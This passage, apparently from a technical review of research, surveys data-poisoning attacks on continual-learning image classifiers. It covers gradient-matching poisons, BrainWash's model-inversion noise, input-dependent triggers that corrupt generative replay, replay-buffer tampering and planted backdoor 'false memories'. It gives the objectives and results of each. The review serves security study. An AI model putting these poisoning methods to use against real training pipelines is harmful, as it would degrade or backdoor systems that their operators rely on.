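The effect on split CIFAR-10 was small. White-box PACOL lowered accuracy on task 1 from 78.3% to 76.9% at the 1% rate, 76.3% at 3% and 75.6% at 5%. Label flipping was weak there too, lowering accuracy by 1 point at the 1% rate and 6 points at 3%. On split SVHN, with the same type of network, label flipping at 3% lowered accuracy by 51 points. The restriction to correct labels therefore can't explain why the attacks had so little effect on split CIFAR-10, and Liu and Ditzler offer no other explanation. Split CIFAR-10 was also their only benchmark not made up of digits,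 so their large effects may not carry over to other kinds of images.

They conclude that white-box PACOL, which reads the victim's parameters, is the most damaging version. This holds on rotated MNIST at the 5% rate, where task 1 lost 4 to 7 points more than under the black-box version. On split MNIST and split SVHN, the black-box version did slightly more damage at that rate, but the differences are within the margin of error.

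PACOL left the other tasks mostly intact. With DGR on split MNIST, the white-box attack at the 5% rate lowered accuracy on task 1 by about 21 points, while each of the other four tasks stayed within 0.2 points of its clean accuracy or improved. Average accuracy across all five fell from 93.6% to 90.0%. A trainer who tracked only this average would see a modest decline, and one who checked only the newest task would see almost no change.

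SI was an exception. On rotated MNIST, the white-box attack cost task 1 12 points, but task 2 also lost 6. The matching objective has no term that protects other tasks, so it is selective only to the extent that the gradient it matches harms the target task without harming the others.

Neither paper compares the attack with random noise of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from matching the gradients. Matching is the more likely cause because the damage is concentrated on task 1, but task 1 may also be the most fragile task, since it is followed by the most training that could interfere with it. Liu and Ditzler say that choosing task 1 as the target loses no generality, but they did not test another target.

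### Training a network to produce the noise

Han and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 by training a second neural network to generate noise for the new task's images. They presented an early version of the attack at a machine-learning safety workshop, in *Training Time Adversarial Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*.

The noise generator's training objective has two parts. One rewards noise that makes the victim worse at the target task. The other is a distillation term, meant to keep the victim's behaviour on the other tasks unchanged. Distillation usually means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. The objective therefore includes selectivity explicitly, whereas PACOL relies on the gradient for it.

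The two parts can conflict because tasks that share a network also share many of its parameters, so the change that most harms the target task may also harm other tasks. The distillation term steers the generator away from such changes, which may reduce the damage to the target task. This hinders an attacker who only wants to do as much harm as possible, but helps one who wants the rest of the model to keep working so that nobody investigates.

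Han and colleagues tested the attack on EWC and SI with variants of MNIST and found that it lowered performance on the targeted task. This result is hard to compare with those for PACOL. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that the published attacks on continual learners, including those of Li and Ditzler and of Han and colleagues, assume different threat models, which define what the attacker may know and change. A larger loss of accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that an attack's method is stronger.

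### What the attacker needs from the old task

All three attacks depend on data from the task that the attacker wants to erase. Label flipping puts the old images into the new training set, where someone may notice them. PACOL uses them only to compute the gradient it tries to match, so the victim never receives them. Training the noise generator requires measuring damage to the target task, which in practice means having examples of that task or a good substitute.

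Having this data also lets the attacker measure the damage to the target task, which a trainer who has deleted it cannot do. The grey-box and black-box versions of PACOL work from other examples of the same task, so the attacker does not always need the exact images the victim trained on. The table shows that the attacker loses little by using these other examples. Anyone can collect them for a task such as reading digits, but an outsider would have much more trouble doing so for a task built on one hospital's scans. Attacks that need no old data would be a greater threat there.

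The grey-box and black-box results may still overstate how well the attack works. Liu and Ditzler drew the separate sample from the same task, so it closely resembled the victim's data. An attacker who collected house numbers in another country, with another camera, would compute a somewhat different gradient. The experiments don't measure how quickly the attack weakens as the attacker's data becomes less like the victim's.

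## Can an attacker cause forgetting without the old data?

A trained model holds enough information about its old data for an attacker to build rough substitutes for it. BrainWash (Abbasi et al., CVPR 2024) relies on this. The attacker reads the victim's current parameters and adds noise to the next task's data before the victim trains on it. The attacker doesn't need old examples or knowledge of the victim's method or penalty strength.

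The attacker first reconstructs stand-ins for the old data from the model, then searches for noise that will make a model trained on the new task do badly on those stand-ins.

### Reconstructing old data from the model

Model inversion keeps a trained model's parameters fixed and adjusts an input image instead. The attacker starts with random pixels, picks a class from an old task, and changes the pixels until the model confidently assigns the image to that class. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin and colleagues (2020) produced realistic images this way from only a trained classifier. Abbasi and colleagues use a similar method.

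In their main experiments, the victim has one shared network, the backbone, which turns an image into a set of features. Each task then has its own output layer, or head. The attacker can tell how many classes an old task had by counting the outputs of its head. For each old task $t$, they solve

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; \sum_j \Big[\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}_j, \hat{y}_j;\, \theta^*, \psi_t^*) + R_{\text{prior}}(\hat{x}_j)\Big] + \alpha\, R_{\text{feat}}(\hat{x})$$

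where $\hat{x}_j$ is a reconstructed image, $\hat{y}_j$ is the class chosen for it, $\theta^*$ are the backbone's parameters and $\psi_t^*$ are those of the head for task $t$.

The first term alone is a poor guide, because a great many images produce the same output and most of them look nothing like the training data. $R_{\text{prior}}$ favours natural-looking images by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and large pixel values. $R_{\text{feat}}$ uses something the network recorded during training. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them and store a running mean and variance of those signals. The reconstructed images have to produce similar statistics. (Running averages favour recent data, so they probably describe the latest tasks better than the first ones. The published results are averages over all the old tasks,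 so they can't show whether the reconstructions of early tasks were worse.)

Deleting the old data therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Trainers can use inversion too. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) generates stand-ins for the old data from the trained model and replays them to prevent forgetting.

### The reckless attacker and the cautious attacker

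With stand-ins $\hat{D}_t$ for each old task, the attacker can write down the two-level problem. Let $T$ be the number of the new task, $D_T$ its clean data and $\delta$ the noise. The reckless attacker solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} L\big(\hat{D}_t;\, \hat\theta(\delta),\, \psi_t^*\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(\delta),\, \hat\psi_T(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta,\,\psi_T}\; L\big(D_T + \delta;\, \theta,\, \psi_T\big)$$

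The old heads $\psi_t^*$ stay fixed and only the backbone changes, so the attack causes forgetting by altering the features until the old heads no longer work on them.

This attacker doesn't care whether the model learns the new task. That suits a victim who deploys the model without checking it, but a victim who tests the model on the new task might notice that something is wrong. The cautious attacker therefore subtracts a second term from the quantity being maximised:

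$$\gamma\, L\big(D_T;\, \hat\theta(\delta),\, \hat\psi_T(\delta)\big)$$

This is the loss on the clean version of the new task after training on the poisoned version. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on keeping that loss low.

Both objectives sum over all the old tasks, so either severe damage to one task or mild damage to many can raise the total. To target one task, an attacker could presumably keep that task's term and subtract the others to protect the remaining tasks, but Abbasi and colleagues didn't test this.

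### Looking one training step ahead

Abbasi and colleagues replace the intractable inner problem, the victim's whole training run on the new task, with a single step:

$$\theta_1(\delta) = \theta^* - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(D_T + \delta;\, \theta^*,\, \psi_T\big)$$

The attacker computes the old tasks' loss at $\theta_1$, works out how each pixel of the noise affected that loss, and adjusts the noise to raise it. They then go back to $\theta^*$, randomly reinitialize the new task's head, and repeat. Reinitializing the head presumably keeps the noise from depending on one starting point, since the attacker can't know the random values the victim's head will start from.

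The simulated step is plain training with no penalty, whatever method the victim uses. The paper justifies this by showing that the noise works against several methods. One reason to expect this is that a penalty anchored at the current parameters has no effect until they move, so a protected victim takes the same first step as an unprotected one.

In the earlier one-parameter example, the poison moved the new task's best value, $m$, from 1 to 5. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the clean data gives $\theta = 0.1$ and an old loss of 0.02. One step on the poisoned data gives $\theta = 0.5$ and an old loss of 0.5, which is 25 times as large. The ratio is the same at the end of training, so an attacker could rank the two datasets correctly without knowing $\lambda$.

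(Measuring the old loss after the step, not before it, is what lets the attacker pick up the effect of curvature.)

The shortcut is less reliable with millions of parameters. EWC holds some parameters much more tightly than others, so noise that looks very harmful after one unprotected step may mainly push on parameters that EWC will hold in place. The simulation also ignores how the noise acts later in training, after the backbone has changed. Abbasi and colleagues cite work showing that the approximation error falls exponentially as the number of simulated steps grows, but all their experiments use one step, the crudest setting.

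### What the noise did to five methods

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned every image in the last task of a sequence. CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet (60,000 pictures in 100 classes) were each split into ten tasks, and tinyImageNet (100,000 pictures in 200 classes) into 20, with ten classes per task. The poison therefore affected 10% of the stream for the first two datasets and 5% for tinyImageNet. All the victims used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network.

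Abbasi and colleagues attacked five regularization-based methods: EWC, memory aware synapses (MAS), Riemannian walk (RWALK), AFEC, and ANCL. The last two are newer and add mechanisms that help the network learn the new task. They tuned each method's penalty before attacking it. They also ran two controls, one with a clean last task and one with uniform random noise of the same maximum size as the poison.

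The controls are good evidence that the attack works at ε = 0.1. Random noise left BWT within 3 points of the clean run in all 15 combinations of method and benchmark. The reckless attacker's noise caused more forgetting than random noise in all 15, by 3 to 23 points. With EWC on CIFAR-100, BWT was −5.2 on clean data, −5.1 with random noise and −12.6 under the reckless attack. With EWC on miniImageNet, the figures were −3.9, −1.5 and −23.1.

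At ε = 0.3 the attack does much more damage, but so does random noise. The table shows BWT for selected results, with accuracy on clean data from the last task in brackets.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean | Random noise | Cautious attacker | Reckless attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | −5.2 (68.3) | −12.2 (57.5) | −24.7 (42.2) | −29.1 (25.5) |
| CIFAR-100 | ANCL | −0.1 (81.5) | −3.6 (68.5) | −6.2 (53.8) | −30.4 (44.3) |
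| CIFAR-100 | RWALK | −6.0 (70.1) | −25.5 (48.8) | −32.5 (47.0) | −21.6 (53.5) |
| miniImageNet | EWC | −3.9 (56.8) | −14.6 (58.0) | −27.9 (32.2) | −34.4 (22.5) |
| miniImageNet | ANCL | −1.8 (74.5) | −7.3 (59.0) | −14.6 (38.0) | −14.1 (21.4) |
| miniImageNet | MAS | −6.7 (54.6) | −18.8 (48.8) | −39.8 (22.6) | −38.4 (16.4) |
| tinyImageNet | EWC | −0.4 (53.0) | −7.3 (44.6) | −28.4 (11.6) | −25.9 (16.2) |
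| tinyImageNet | AFEC | −1.3 (51.6) | −13.5 (34.0) | −26.2 (15.0) | −27.8 (14.8) |
| tinyImageNet | RWALK | −14.1 (40.6) | −29.8 (21.2) | −33.5 (26.6) | −33.3 (25.8) |

With EWC on CIFAR-100, the reckless attack raised forgetting by about 24 points over the clean run. Random noise raised it by 7 points, so roughly 30% of the damage needed no optimization. The proportion is far higher with RWALK, where random noise did more harm than the reckless attack on CIFAR-100 and only 3.5 points less on tinyImageNet.

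An ε of 0.3 is enough to turn a mid-grey pixel dark or light, so anyone looking at the pictures would probably notice the noise. The results at ε = 0.1 are less dramatic but better evidence that the optimization works.

The published figures have no error bars, and some look unstable. Adding random noise at ε = 0.1 raised EWC's accuracy on the last miniImageNet task from 56.8% to 64.2%, and lowered RWALK's from 66.3% to 53.6%. Differences of a few points between two methods or two attackers therefore mean little. Abbasi and colleagues single out ANCL and RWALK as the methods that best withstood the attack, which fits their miniImageNet results. But on CIFAR-100, the reckless attack at ε = 0.3 took ANCL from almost no forgetting to a BWT of −30.4, the worst of the five methods.

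### How cautious is the cautious attacker?

At ε = 0.3, the cautious attacker left the model with higher accuracy on the new task than the reckless one did in 13 of the 15 combinations. That accuracy was still 12 to 41 points below the clean run. With EWC on tinyImageNet, it fell from 53% to 12%, where guessing would give 10%. A trainer with clean test images would almost certainly notice a drop that large.

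The one-step approximation may partly explain this. The cautious term measures how well the model does on the new task after a single step, when the head for that task is still close to random. The loss at that point is a poor predictor of the model's accuracy at the end of training. Simulating more steps might make the attack harder to notice.

At ε = 0.1 the cautious attack sometimes escaped notice. With RWALK on tinyImageNet, accuracy on the new task fell by less than 2 points while BWT went from −14.1 to −25.9. With MAS on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by about a point and BWT went from −1.8 to −5.8. In other cases the noise was neither subtle nor very effective. For ANCL on CIFAR-100, for example, it lowered accuracy on the new task by 20 points and BWT by less than a point.

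All these accuracies were measured on clean images, which the trainer may not have. If an attacker has poisoned the whole task, a validation set split from the same data is poisoned too. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* found, with a different kind of poison, that accuracy on such a validation set looked reasonable while accuracy on clean test images was much lower.

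### How much do the reconstructed images add?

Abbasi and colleagues repeated the attack on EWC with CIFAR-100, using three sources of old data: images from inversion without the two extra terms, images from the full inversion method, and the real images. They also tried three existing poisoning attacks that don't use old tasks. Unlearnable Examples and DeepConfuse add noise that stops a model from learning the poisoned data properly. The third, MetaPoison, is the source of BrainWash's few-step approximation. The controls provide a rough scale for judging these results.

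| Data in the last task | Stand-ins for old data | BWT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | −5.2 |
| Random noise, ε = 0.3 | None | −12.2 |
| DeepConfuse | None | −19.4 |
| Unlearnable Examples | None | −21.4 |
| MetaPoison | None | −22.9 |
| BrainWash | Basic inversion | −23.6 |
| BrainWash | Full inversion | −28.8 |
| BrainWash | Real images | −28.2 |

The attacker lost nothing by having reconstructions instead of the real images. The half-point difference in favour of the reconstructions is surely chance.

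The rest of the table suggests that model inversion contributes less. If the rival attacks had the same noise bound, MetaPoison caused about three quarters of BrainWash's extra forgetting without any information about the old tasks, and it left accuracy on the new task higher (35% against 25.5% for the reckless attacker). BrainWash with basic inversion barely beat MetaPoison. Much of the forgetting thus seems to come from making the network fit heavily corrupted data, which moves the backbone a long way, regardless of direction. Good reconstructions added perhaps 5 or 6 points. This comparison covers only one method on one benchmark at the larger bound. The reconstructions may matter more at ε = 0.1, where random noise did almost nothing, but the paper has no such comparison.

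### Poison rate, sequence length and architecture

Abbasi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into five tasks and found that poisoning less of the last task or using a smaller ε reduced forgetting. They conclude that the attack remains effective even when it poisons only a small share of the stream.

They then divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each, poisoned the 10th, 15th or 20th, and measured forgetting immediately afterwards. BWT was −17.5, −14.6 and −14.0 respectively, compared with about −1 to −2 for clean data. They attribute the smaller effect of poisoning later tasks to the poison's shrinking share of the stream, from 10% to 5%. That explanation is odd for EWC, which doesn't train on old data again, so the amount of old data shouldn't matter directly. The effect could equally well have shrunk because EWC's penalty had accumulated over more tasks.

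The decline is also partly due to averaging over more tasks. Poisoning the 10th task caused an average of 16 extra points of forgetting on each of nine earlier tasks, or about 145 points in total. Poisoning the 20th caused an average of 12 extra points on each of 19 earlier tasks, or about 226 in total. The same amount of poison caused more total forgetting in the longer sequence because there were more earlier tasks to forget.

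Changing the network made a larger difference. Against ANCL on CIFAR-100, the attack lowered BWT by 30 points with ResNet-18 but by only 11 with RegNetX, another image-recognition network. The attack works on both, but the headline figures may depend a good deal on using ResNet-18.

### Separate heads, shared heads and the need for the weights

In all the tests on regularization-based methods, the victim model had a separate head for each task and was given the correct head to use at test time. This is the easiest scenario for a continual learner, which explains why forgetting on clean data was so mild.

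The 2024 version of the paper adds one class-incremental test with a shared head, using two exemplar replay methods, ER and ER-ACE. Each method stored 1,000 old examples from CIFAR-100, which was split into ten tasks, and the attacker was reckless with ε = 0.3. ER's BWT fell from −18.9 to −23.1 when the attacker used reconstructed images, and to −27.7 when they could read the stored examples. ER-ACE's BWT fell from −9.8 to −16.6 with reconstructed images and to −17.0 with the stored examples. Access to real data strengthened the attack on ER but made almost no difference against ER-ACE.

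These effects are much smaller than those on EWC, and the test has no random-noise control. Random noise of the same size lowered EWC's score on this benchmark by 7 points, more than the 4 points that ER lost to the attack with reconstructed images. So it isn't clear that optimizing the noise achieved anything against ER unless the attacker could read its memory.

BrainWash needs the model's weights instead of the old data. The timing is demanding because the attacker must copy the weights after the victim has learned the previous task, then compute the noise and insert the poisoned data before training on the next task begins. In their paper on single-task poisoning, Pawlak and colleagues consider access to the model unrealistic and study attackers without it. Abbasi and colleagues measured BrainWash's damage immediately after the poisoned task, so their results don't show whether the old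 knowledge would partly return or decline further as the victim learned clean tasks.

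## How can poison turn replay against the learner?

BrainWash damages earlier tasks while the model trains on the poisoned one. In an attack on generative replay, the model can learn the poisoned task well, with the damage appearing only when the next task begins. Kang and colleagues presented an early version of such an attack in a 2022 workshop paper, *Continual Poisoning of Generative Models to Promote Catastrophic Forgetting*, and published the attack at ICML 2023.

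Here the attacker poisons the target task itself, so the attack has to happen while the model is first learning that task. In *PACOL*, the attacks on generative replay instead poisoned tasks that came after the target. The drop in accuracy comes later, which helps the attacker because the victim has by then discarded the task's data and can't train on it again.

### A wrong label tied to a trigger

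The victim in these experiments has a separate generator for each earlier task. Each generator produces an image for a given label, such as "1", and the classifier rehearses these image-label pairs while it learns a new task. The attacker can change the current task's training data but can't inspect the victim's classifier, its generators or the images they produce. Instead, the attacker trains surrogates for the classifier and the generators.

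The attacker mislabels some of the task's images and adds a trigger to each of them. A separate neural network generates each trigger from the image it will be added to. Since only images with triggers have wrong labels, the classifier can fit those labels by associating them with the triggers. It still classifies clean images correctly, so a trainer who tests it on clean data sees nothing unusual.

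The victim then trains the generator on the same poisoned data. The generator learns which kinds of image go with each label, but it reproduces the triggers poorly. When the next task begins, the classifier rehearses images that have wrong labels and no trigger. It can no longer link the wrong labels to triggers, so training on these images makes it worse at classifying ordinary ones.

Suppose a task contains 1,000 images of 0s and 1,000 of 1s, and the attacker adds a trigger to 250 of each and swaps their labels. The images labelled "1" are then 750 real 1s and 250 triggered 0s. If the victim's generator reproduced this mixture without the triggers, a quarter of the images it produced for the label "1" would be plain 0s.

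To construct the poison, the attacker trains the surrogate classifier $C$ and the trigger network $B$ together. In simplified notation, they minimise

$$\sum_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})} \ell\big(C(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y}\big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{div}} \sum_{(x,\hat{x})} \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert}{\lVert B(x)-B(\hat{x})\rVert}$$

The first sum is the classification loss on the poisoned task and the surrogate's replayed data. It is low when the classifier gives triggered images their false labels and all other images their true ones. The second sum is high when two different images receive similar triggers, so minimizing it trains the network to vary the triggers. Some images carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label. These "cross" examples teach the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for.

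Neither sum measures forgetting. The attacker has to finish before the later tasks arrive, so they can't optimise the poison against those tasks as BrainWash does. The attack relies on the generator failing to reproduce the triggers.

Kang and colleagues also tried plain label flipping, giving 25% of each task's images wrong labels without adding triggers. From the second task on, accuracy on the current task fell below 20%, compared with about 100% without an attack. A trainer would notice this at once. (Label flipping in the *PACOL* experiments did much less harm to the current task because it mislabelled images from an old one.)

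### Why the trigger has to vary

A fixed trigger would not cause this kind of forgetting. If every mislabelled image has a white square in one corner, the generator learns to draw the square. The classifier then rehearses the wrong labels together with the square, so it learns a backdoor but still classifies clean images correctly.

Kang and colleagues tested this on split MNIST by training detectors that recognised each kind of trigger with 97% accuracy. The fixed white square appeared in generated images about as often as in the training images. When 90% of the training images carried a trigger that varied with the input, only 40% of the generated images did.

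They then put triggers on 25% of the training images, trained a generator on them, and trained a new classifier on the generator's output. With the fixed trigger, adding the square to a test image fooled this classifier every time, but with varying triggers the success rate fell to zero. If any varying triggers survived in the generator's output, they did not survive well enough to teach the new classifier the backdoor.

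Variety alone doesn't stop a generator from reproducing triggers. When Kang and colleagues placed squares, triangles and circles of random colours at random positions, a generative adversarial network (GAN) reproduced them easily. The triggers that a GAN fails to reproduce seem to be harder because each one depends on the rest of its image in a complicated way. Kang and colleagues suggest that a generator of limited capacity would need far more examples to learn this relationship, but they leave a theoretical analysis to later work.

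The attack might therefore fail against a better generator. Kang and colleagues tested GANs and a variational autoencoder, another type of generative model. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) found that diffusion models, a newer type, reproduced a fixed trigger even more often than it appeared in their training data. That result doesn't show whether they would also reproduce triggers that vary with the input.

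The source of the labels matters too. Van de Ven and Tolias used a saved copy of the old classifier to label the generated images. That classifier is accurate on images without triggers, so it should correctly label a generated 0 that has lost its trigger. The mechanism would then largely fail, though distorted images could still do harm. Kang and colleagues tested only generators that work with labels as well as images.

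### How much the model forgot

In the main experiments, 25% of each task's images had a wrong label and a trigger, and another 15% were cross examples. The attacker therefore changed 40% of the stream, whereas label flipping in the *PACOL* experiments used at most 2%. Each trigger could change up to 5% of an image's pixels.

The table gives approximate accuracy on earlier tasks after the model was trained on later ones. "Backdoor rate" is the share of each task's images with both a wrong label and a trigger.

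| Benchmark | Backdoor rate | Cross examples | No replay | Clean replay | Poisoned replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split MNIST | 25% | 15% | 0% | High | 25% |
| Split MNIST | 15% | 10% | 0% | High | 30% |
| Split MNIST | 5% | 5% | 0% | High | Above 70% |
| Split MNIST, different surrogate architecture | 5% | 5% | Not stated | 90% | 35% |
| Fashion-MNIST, then MNIST | 25% | 15% | 14% | 66% | 17% |
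| Split CIFAR-10 | 25% | 15% | 0% | Well above 0% | 0% |

On split MNIST, the model reached nearly 100% on each task while training on it, then dropped to about 25% on that task after moving to the next. On split CIFAR-10, the poison removed the whole benefit of replay. Accuracy on the current task was as high as in the run without replay, so a trainer checking only that task would have had no warning.

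In the Fashion-MNIST sequence, the model learned ten kinds of clothing and then ten digits, using the same ten labels for both, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Accuracy on the clothing task ended at 66% with clean replay and 17% under attack, so the attack accounts for about 49 points. Kang and colleagues emphasise the larger fall from 93% to 17%, which includes the forgetting that occurs with clean replay. When they used a variational autoencoder as the generator, accuracy on the clothing task fell from 91% to 27%. The attack also increased forgetting on permuted MNIST and on a sequence of ten two-class tasks made from handwritten letters and digits.

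The two tests at a 5% backdoor rate are hard to reconcile. In one, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed above 70%, which would make the attack fairly weak at that rate. In the other, accuracy fell from 90% to 35%, even though the surrogate classifier had a different architecture from the victim's, which would normally make poison less effective. The paper presents the second result as evidence that the attack works at low rates without knowledge of the victim's architecture, but it does not explain why the first attack did so much less damage.

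### Wrong labels may not explain all of the damage

It is also surprising that wrong labels at a 25% rate could do so much damage. Suppose the model gives an old image probability $p$ of belonging to its true class. As shown earlier, the loss gradient is $-(1-p)\nabla z$ under the correct label and $p\,\nabla z$ under the wrong one. If a share $q$ of the rehearsed images of a class have wrong labels, and the network can't distinguish them from the others, the average gradient is

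$$-(1-q)(1-p)\,\nabla z + q\,p\,\nabla z = \big(p-(1-q)\big)\,\nabla z$$

This is zero at $p = 1-q$. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the model should end up giving the true class a probability of 75%. It would be less confident than before, but its prediction would still be correct.

Kang and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in replay by using a classifier trained on clean MNIST to check the generated images. After five tasks, the classifier disagreed with the label on 24% of the images. In their digit-by-digit breakdown, confusions between the two digits of one task account for only about 5 of those 24 percentage points. In most of the other cases, the classifier classified the image as a digit from a different task.

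Each generator had presumably seen only its own task's two digits, so these images are more likely to be distorted than good pictures of other digits. Kang and colleagues say that the generator tends to turn the triggers into something like random noise. They don't give the same count for clean generators, so it isn't clear how many of the disagreements the poison caused.

The split CIFAR-10 result also suggests that the attack does more than introduce wrong labels. A model that was only unsure which of a task's two classes was which would still have been right about half the time. The attacked model's accuracy was 0%, the same as without any replay, when the model had stopped choosing the old classes at all. The attack may therefore work partly by making the generated images too poor to protect the old task. Filtering outliers from those images recovered only a little accuracy on split MNIST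 and almost none on split CIFAR-10.

Neither point rules out Kang and colleagues' explanation. In their experiments, plain label flipping at a 25% rate did far more damage than the calculation predicts, so their classifiers may have been unusually sensitive to wrong labels. Testing poisoned generated images with corrected labels would separate the two effects, but the paper includes no such test.

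### Rehearsing poison from a buffer

Exemplar replay stores exact copies, so a triggered image keeps its trigger. Kang and colleagues point out that a generator that reproduced its training data would defeat their attack, and the same reasoning applies to a replay buffer. The classifier would rehearse the wrong labels with their triggers and still do well on clean images. To make the model forget, the attacker needs mislabelled examples without triggers, or some other kind of poison.

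Once a poisoned example enters the replay buffer, the model may train on it many times. Suppose the buffer holds 500 examples and the learner replays 50 of them at each of the 1,000 training steps in a later task. The model then sees each buffered example 100 times on average during that task. If it made ten passes through the original task's data, it saw each example only ten times while learning that task.

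*Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) argues that this repetition can give a small share of poisoned examples a large influence. But the learner replays clean examples just as often. If 5% of the stored examples of a class have wrong labels, then by the calculation above, the effects of the clean and mislabeled examples balance when the learner gives the true class a 95% probability, however many times it replays the buffer.

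The argument is stronger for backdoors because clean stored images don't carry the trigger, so they provide no direct evidence against the false association. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) describes backdoors that last through later tasks in replay-based learners.

The share of poison in the buffer also depends on how the learner chooses what to store. If 100 of a task's 10,000 images have wrong labels, a random selection of 200 will contain about two of them. Some methods favour examples that are difficult for the model, and mislabelled images tend to be difficult. If such a method stored all 100, they would fill half the buffer. A method such as iCaRL, which stores representative examples of each class, would probably store fewer of them.

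Repetition can also make wrong labels harder to find. In *May the Forgetting Be with You*, Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024) randomly corrupted 40% of the labels in split CIFAR-10 and tracked the loss on stored examples from the first task while the model learned the second. With ordinary replay, the model fitted the correct and incorrect labels so well that their losses became indistinguishable. When they switched replay off in alternate epochs, the loss on mislabelled examples rose sharply while the loss on clean ones stayed low, because the model needed continued rehearsal to retain the wrong labels it had memorised.

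Random label errors in the stream can speed up forgetting, even when nobody chose them to do harm. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, trained models with exemplar replay while varying the share of wrong labels from 0% to 60%. Higher shares led to sharp drops in accuracy on the first task. The researchers suspect that the corrupted buffer caused the drops, but the new tasks' data also contained errors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stored errors.

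*Catastrophic Learning* (August 2026) tests deliberate poisoning of incoming data. One of its attacks keeps a class's label but replaces all its images with images of a later class. On CIFAR-10, with one class per task, this increased forgetting by up to about 25% across iCaRL, ER-ACE and DER, which adds new parts to its network for each task and freezes the old ones. The result is hard to interpret as lost knowledge, because the model never received correct images of the poisoned class.

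Another attack in the paper slightly altered just under half of a task's images, on average. It worsened forgetting in more than 60% of the tasks for iCaRL and ER-ACE, but not for DER. The paper doesn't examine what the buffers contained, so the damage could have come from training on the poisoned task instead of rehearsing it later.

### Changing the stored examples directly

An attacker who can write to the buffer doesn't need to get poison past the learner's selection rule. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of attack on a model that classifies network traffic as benign or as one of seven kinds of attack. The model learned the eight classes in four tasks and stored 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training examples. The attacker could edit the stored examples but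 had no access to the model's parameters.

When the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label, overall accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%. Ariffin and colleagues describe this as a collapse at a 1% poison rate, but the 1% is the size of the buffer relative to the training data. The buffer held no clean examples to counteract the wrong labels, and the experiment doesn't test what would happen if an attacker flipped only 1% or 5% of the stored labels.

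The model did about as badly without any replay, at 0.52%. Both figures are close to the share of test examples that belong to the last task, 1,181 out of 227,723. Accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen almost to zero, so nearly all the correct answers must have come from the last task, and there were about as many of them as there were test examples in that task. This suggests that the poisoned model did learn the last task, although Ariffin and colleagues conclude that it couldn't learn even the current task and put almost everything in one class.

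The other accuracy measure, macro-F1, supports this reading. It averages a score between 0 and 1 over the eight classes, so a model that recognised only one class could score at most 0.125. The poisoned model scored 0.207, so it must have recognised at least two. It had probably learned the last task well and forgotten the earlier ones.

Ariffin and colleagues say that anyone monitoring overall accuracy would see it collapse, which is true if they have clean test data from the old tasks. A trainer who checked only the newest task might miss the attack.

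In a second experiment, the attacker changed the timing features of some stored examples and labelled them as benign, so that attack traffic with the same timing pattern would pass as benign. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%. The estimated success rate was 95% to 100% in six of nine measurements, but the other three were above 100%, including one at 220%. Ariffin and colleagues attribute these impossible values to how they estimated the rate, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Both experiments used one dataset and one random seed.

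An attacker may not need to change the buffer's contents. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) found that biasing which stored examples are replayed can also worsen forgetting.

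## Can poison plant false behaviour instead of erasing knowledge?

An attacker can make a model fail on an old task without erasing what it learned about that task. The attacker plants a backdoor in a later task's training data, then adds the trigger to inputs from the old task at test time. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) calls this a false memory, by analogy with people who remember events that never happened.

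They trained a network with EWC on five tasks of permuted MNIST and, separately, on five tasks of split MNIST. They targeted task 1 but left its training data clean. In one or more later tasks, they put a grey 3×3 square in the corner of 1% of the training images and gave those images a wrong label. The wrong label was always 0 on permuted MNIST and the first digit of the task's pair on split MNIST, so a 3 with the square was labelled 2.

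With poison in all four later tasks of permuted MNIST, the model still classified 98% of ordinary task 1 images correctly, the same as a model trained on clean data. When half of the test images carried the square, accuracy fell to 69%. The model had not forgotten task 1, although the paper calls this drop forgetting. BWT measured on ordinary images would show no damage.

Real forgetting harms everyone who uses the old task, and the attacker has nothing more to do once training ends. A false memory does harm only when somebody puts the trigger on an input, so the attacker needs access to the deployed model's inputs as well as its training data. In return, the attacker chooses which inputs fail and what the model answers. The attack is also harder to find, since clean test images from task 1 would not reveal it. (Kang and colleagues' triggers worked differently: they were a means to real forgetting.)

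### How much does 1% of one task's data achieve?

Umer and colleagues claim that poisoning 1% of a single task's data is enough, which is 0.2% of the whole stream if there are five equal tasks. We can check this claim using their results, because when half of the test images carry the square, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy with the square and the accuracy without it. The last column below gives the resulting accuracy with the square, assuming that the triggered images were a random half of the test set.

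| Benchmark | Poisoned tasks | Task 1, no trigger | Task 1, half triggered | Implied accuracy on triggered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permuted MNIST | 2 to 5 | 98.0 | 68.6 | 39 |
| Permuted MNIST | 4 and 5 | 98.0 | 90.4 | 83 |
| Permuted MNIST | 5 only | 98.1 | 91.4 | 85 |
| Split MNIST | 2 to 5 | 98.6 | 76.1 | 54 |
| Split MNIST | 4 and 5 | 98.3 | 76.0 | 54 |
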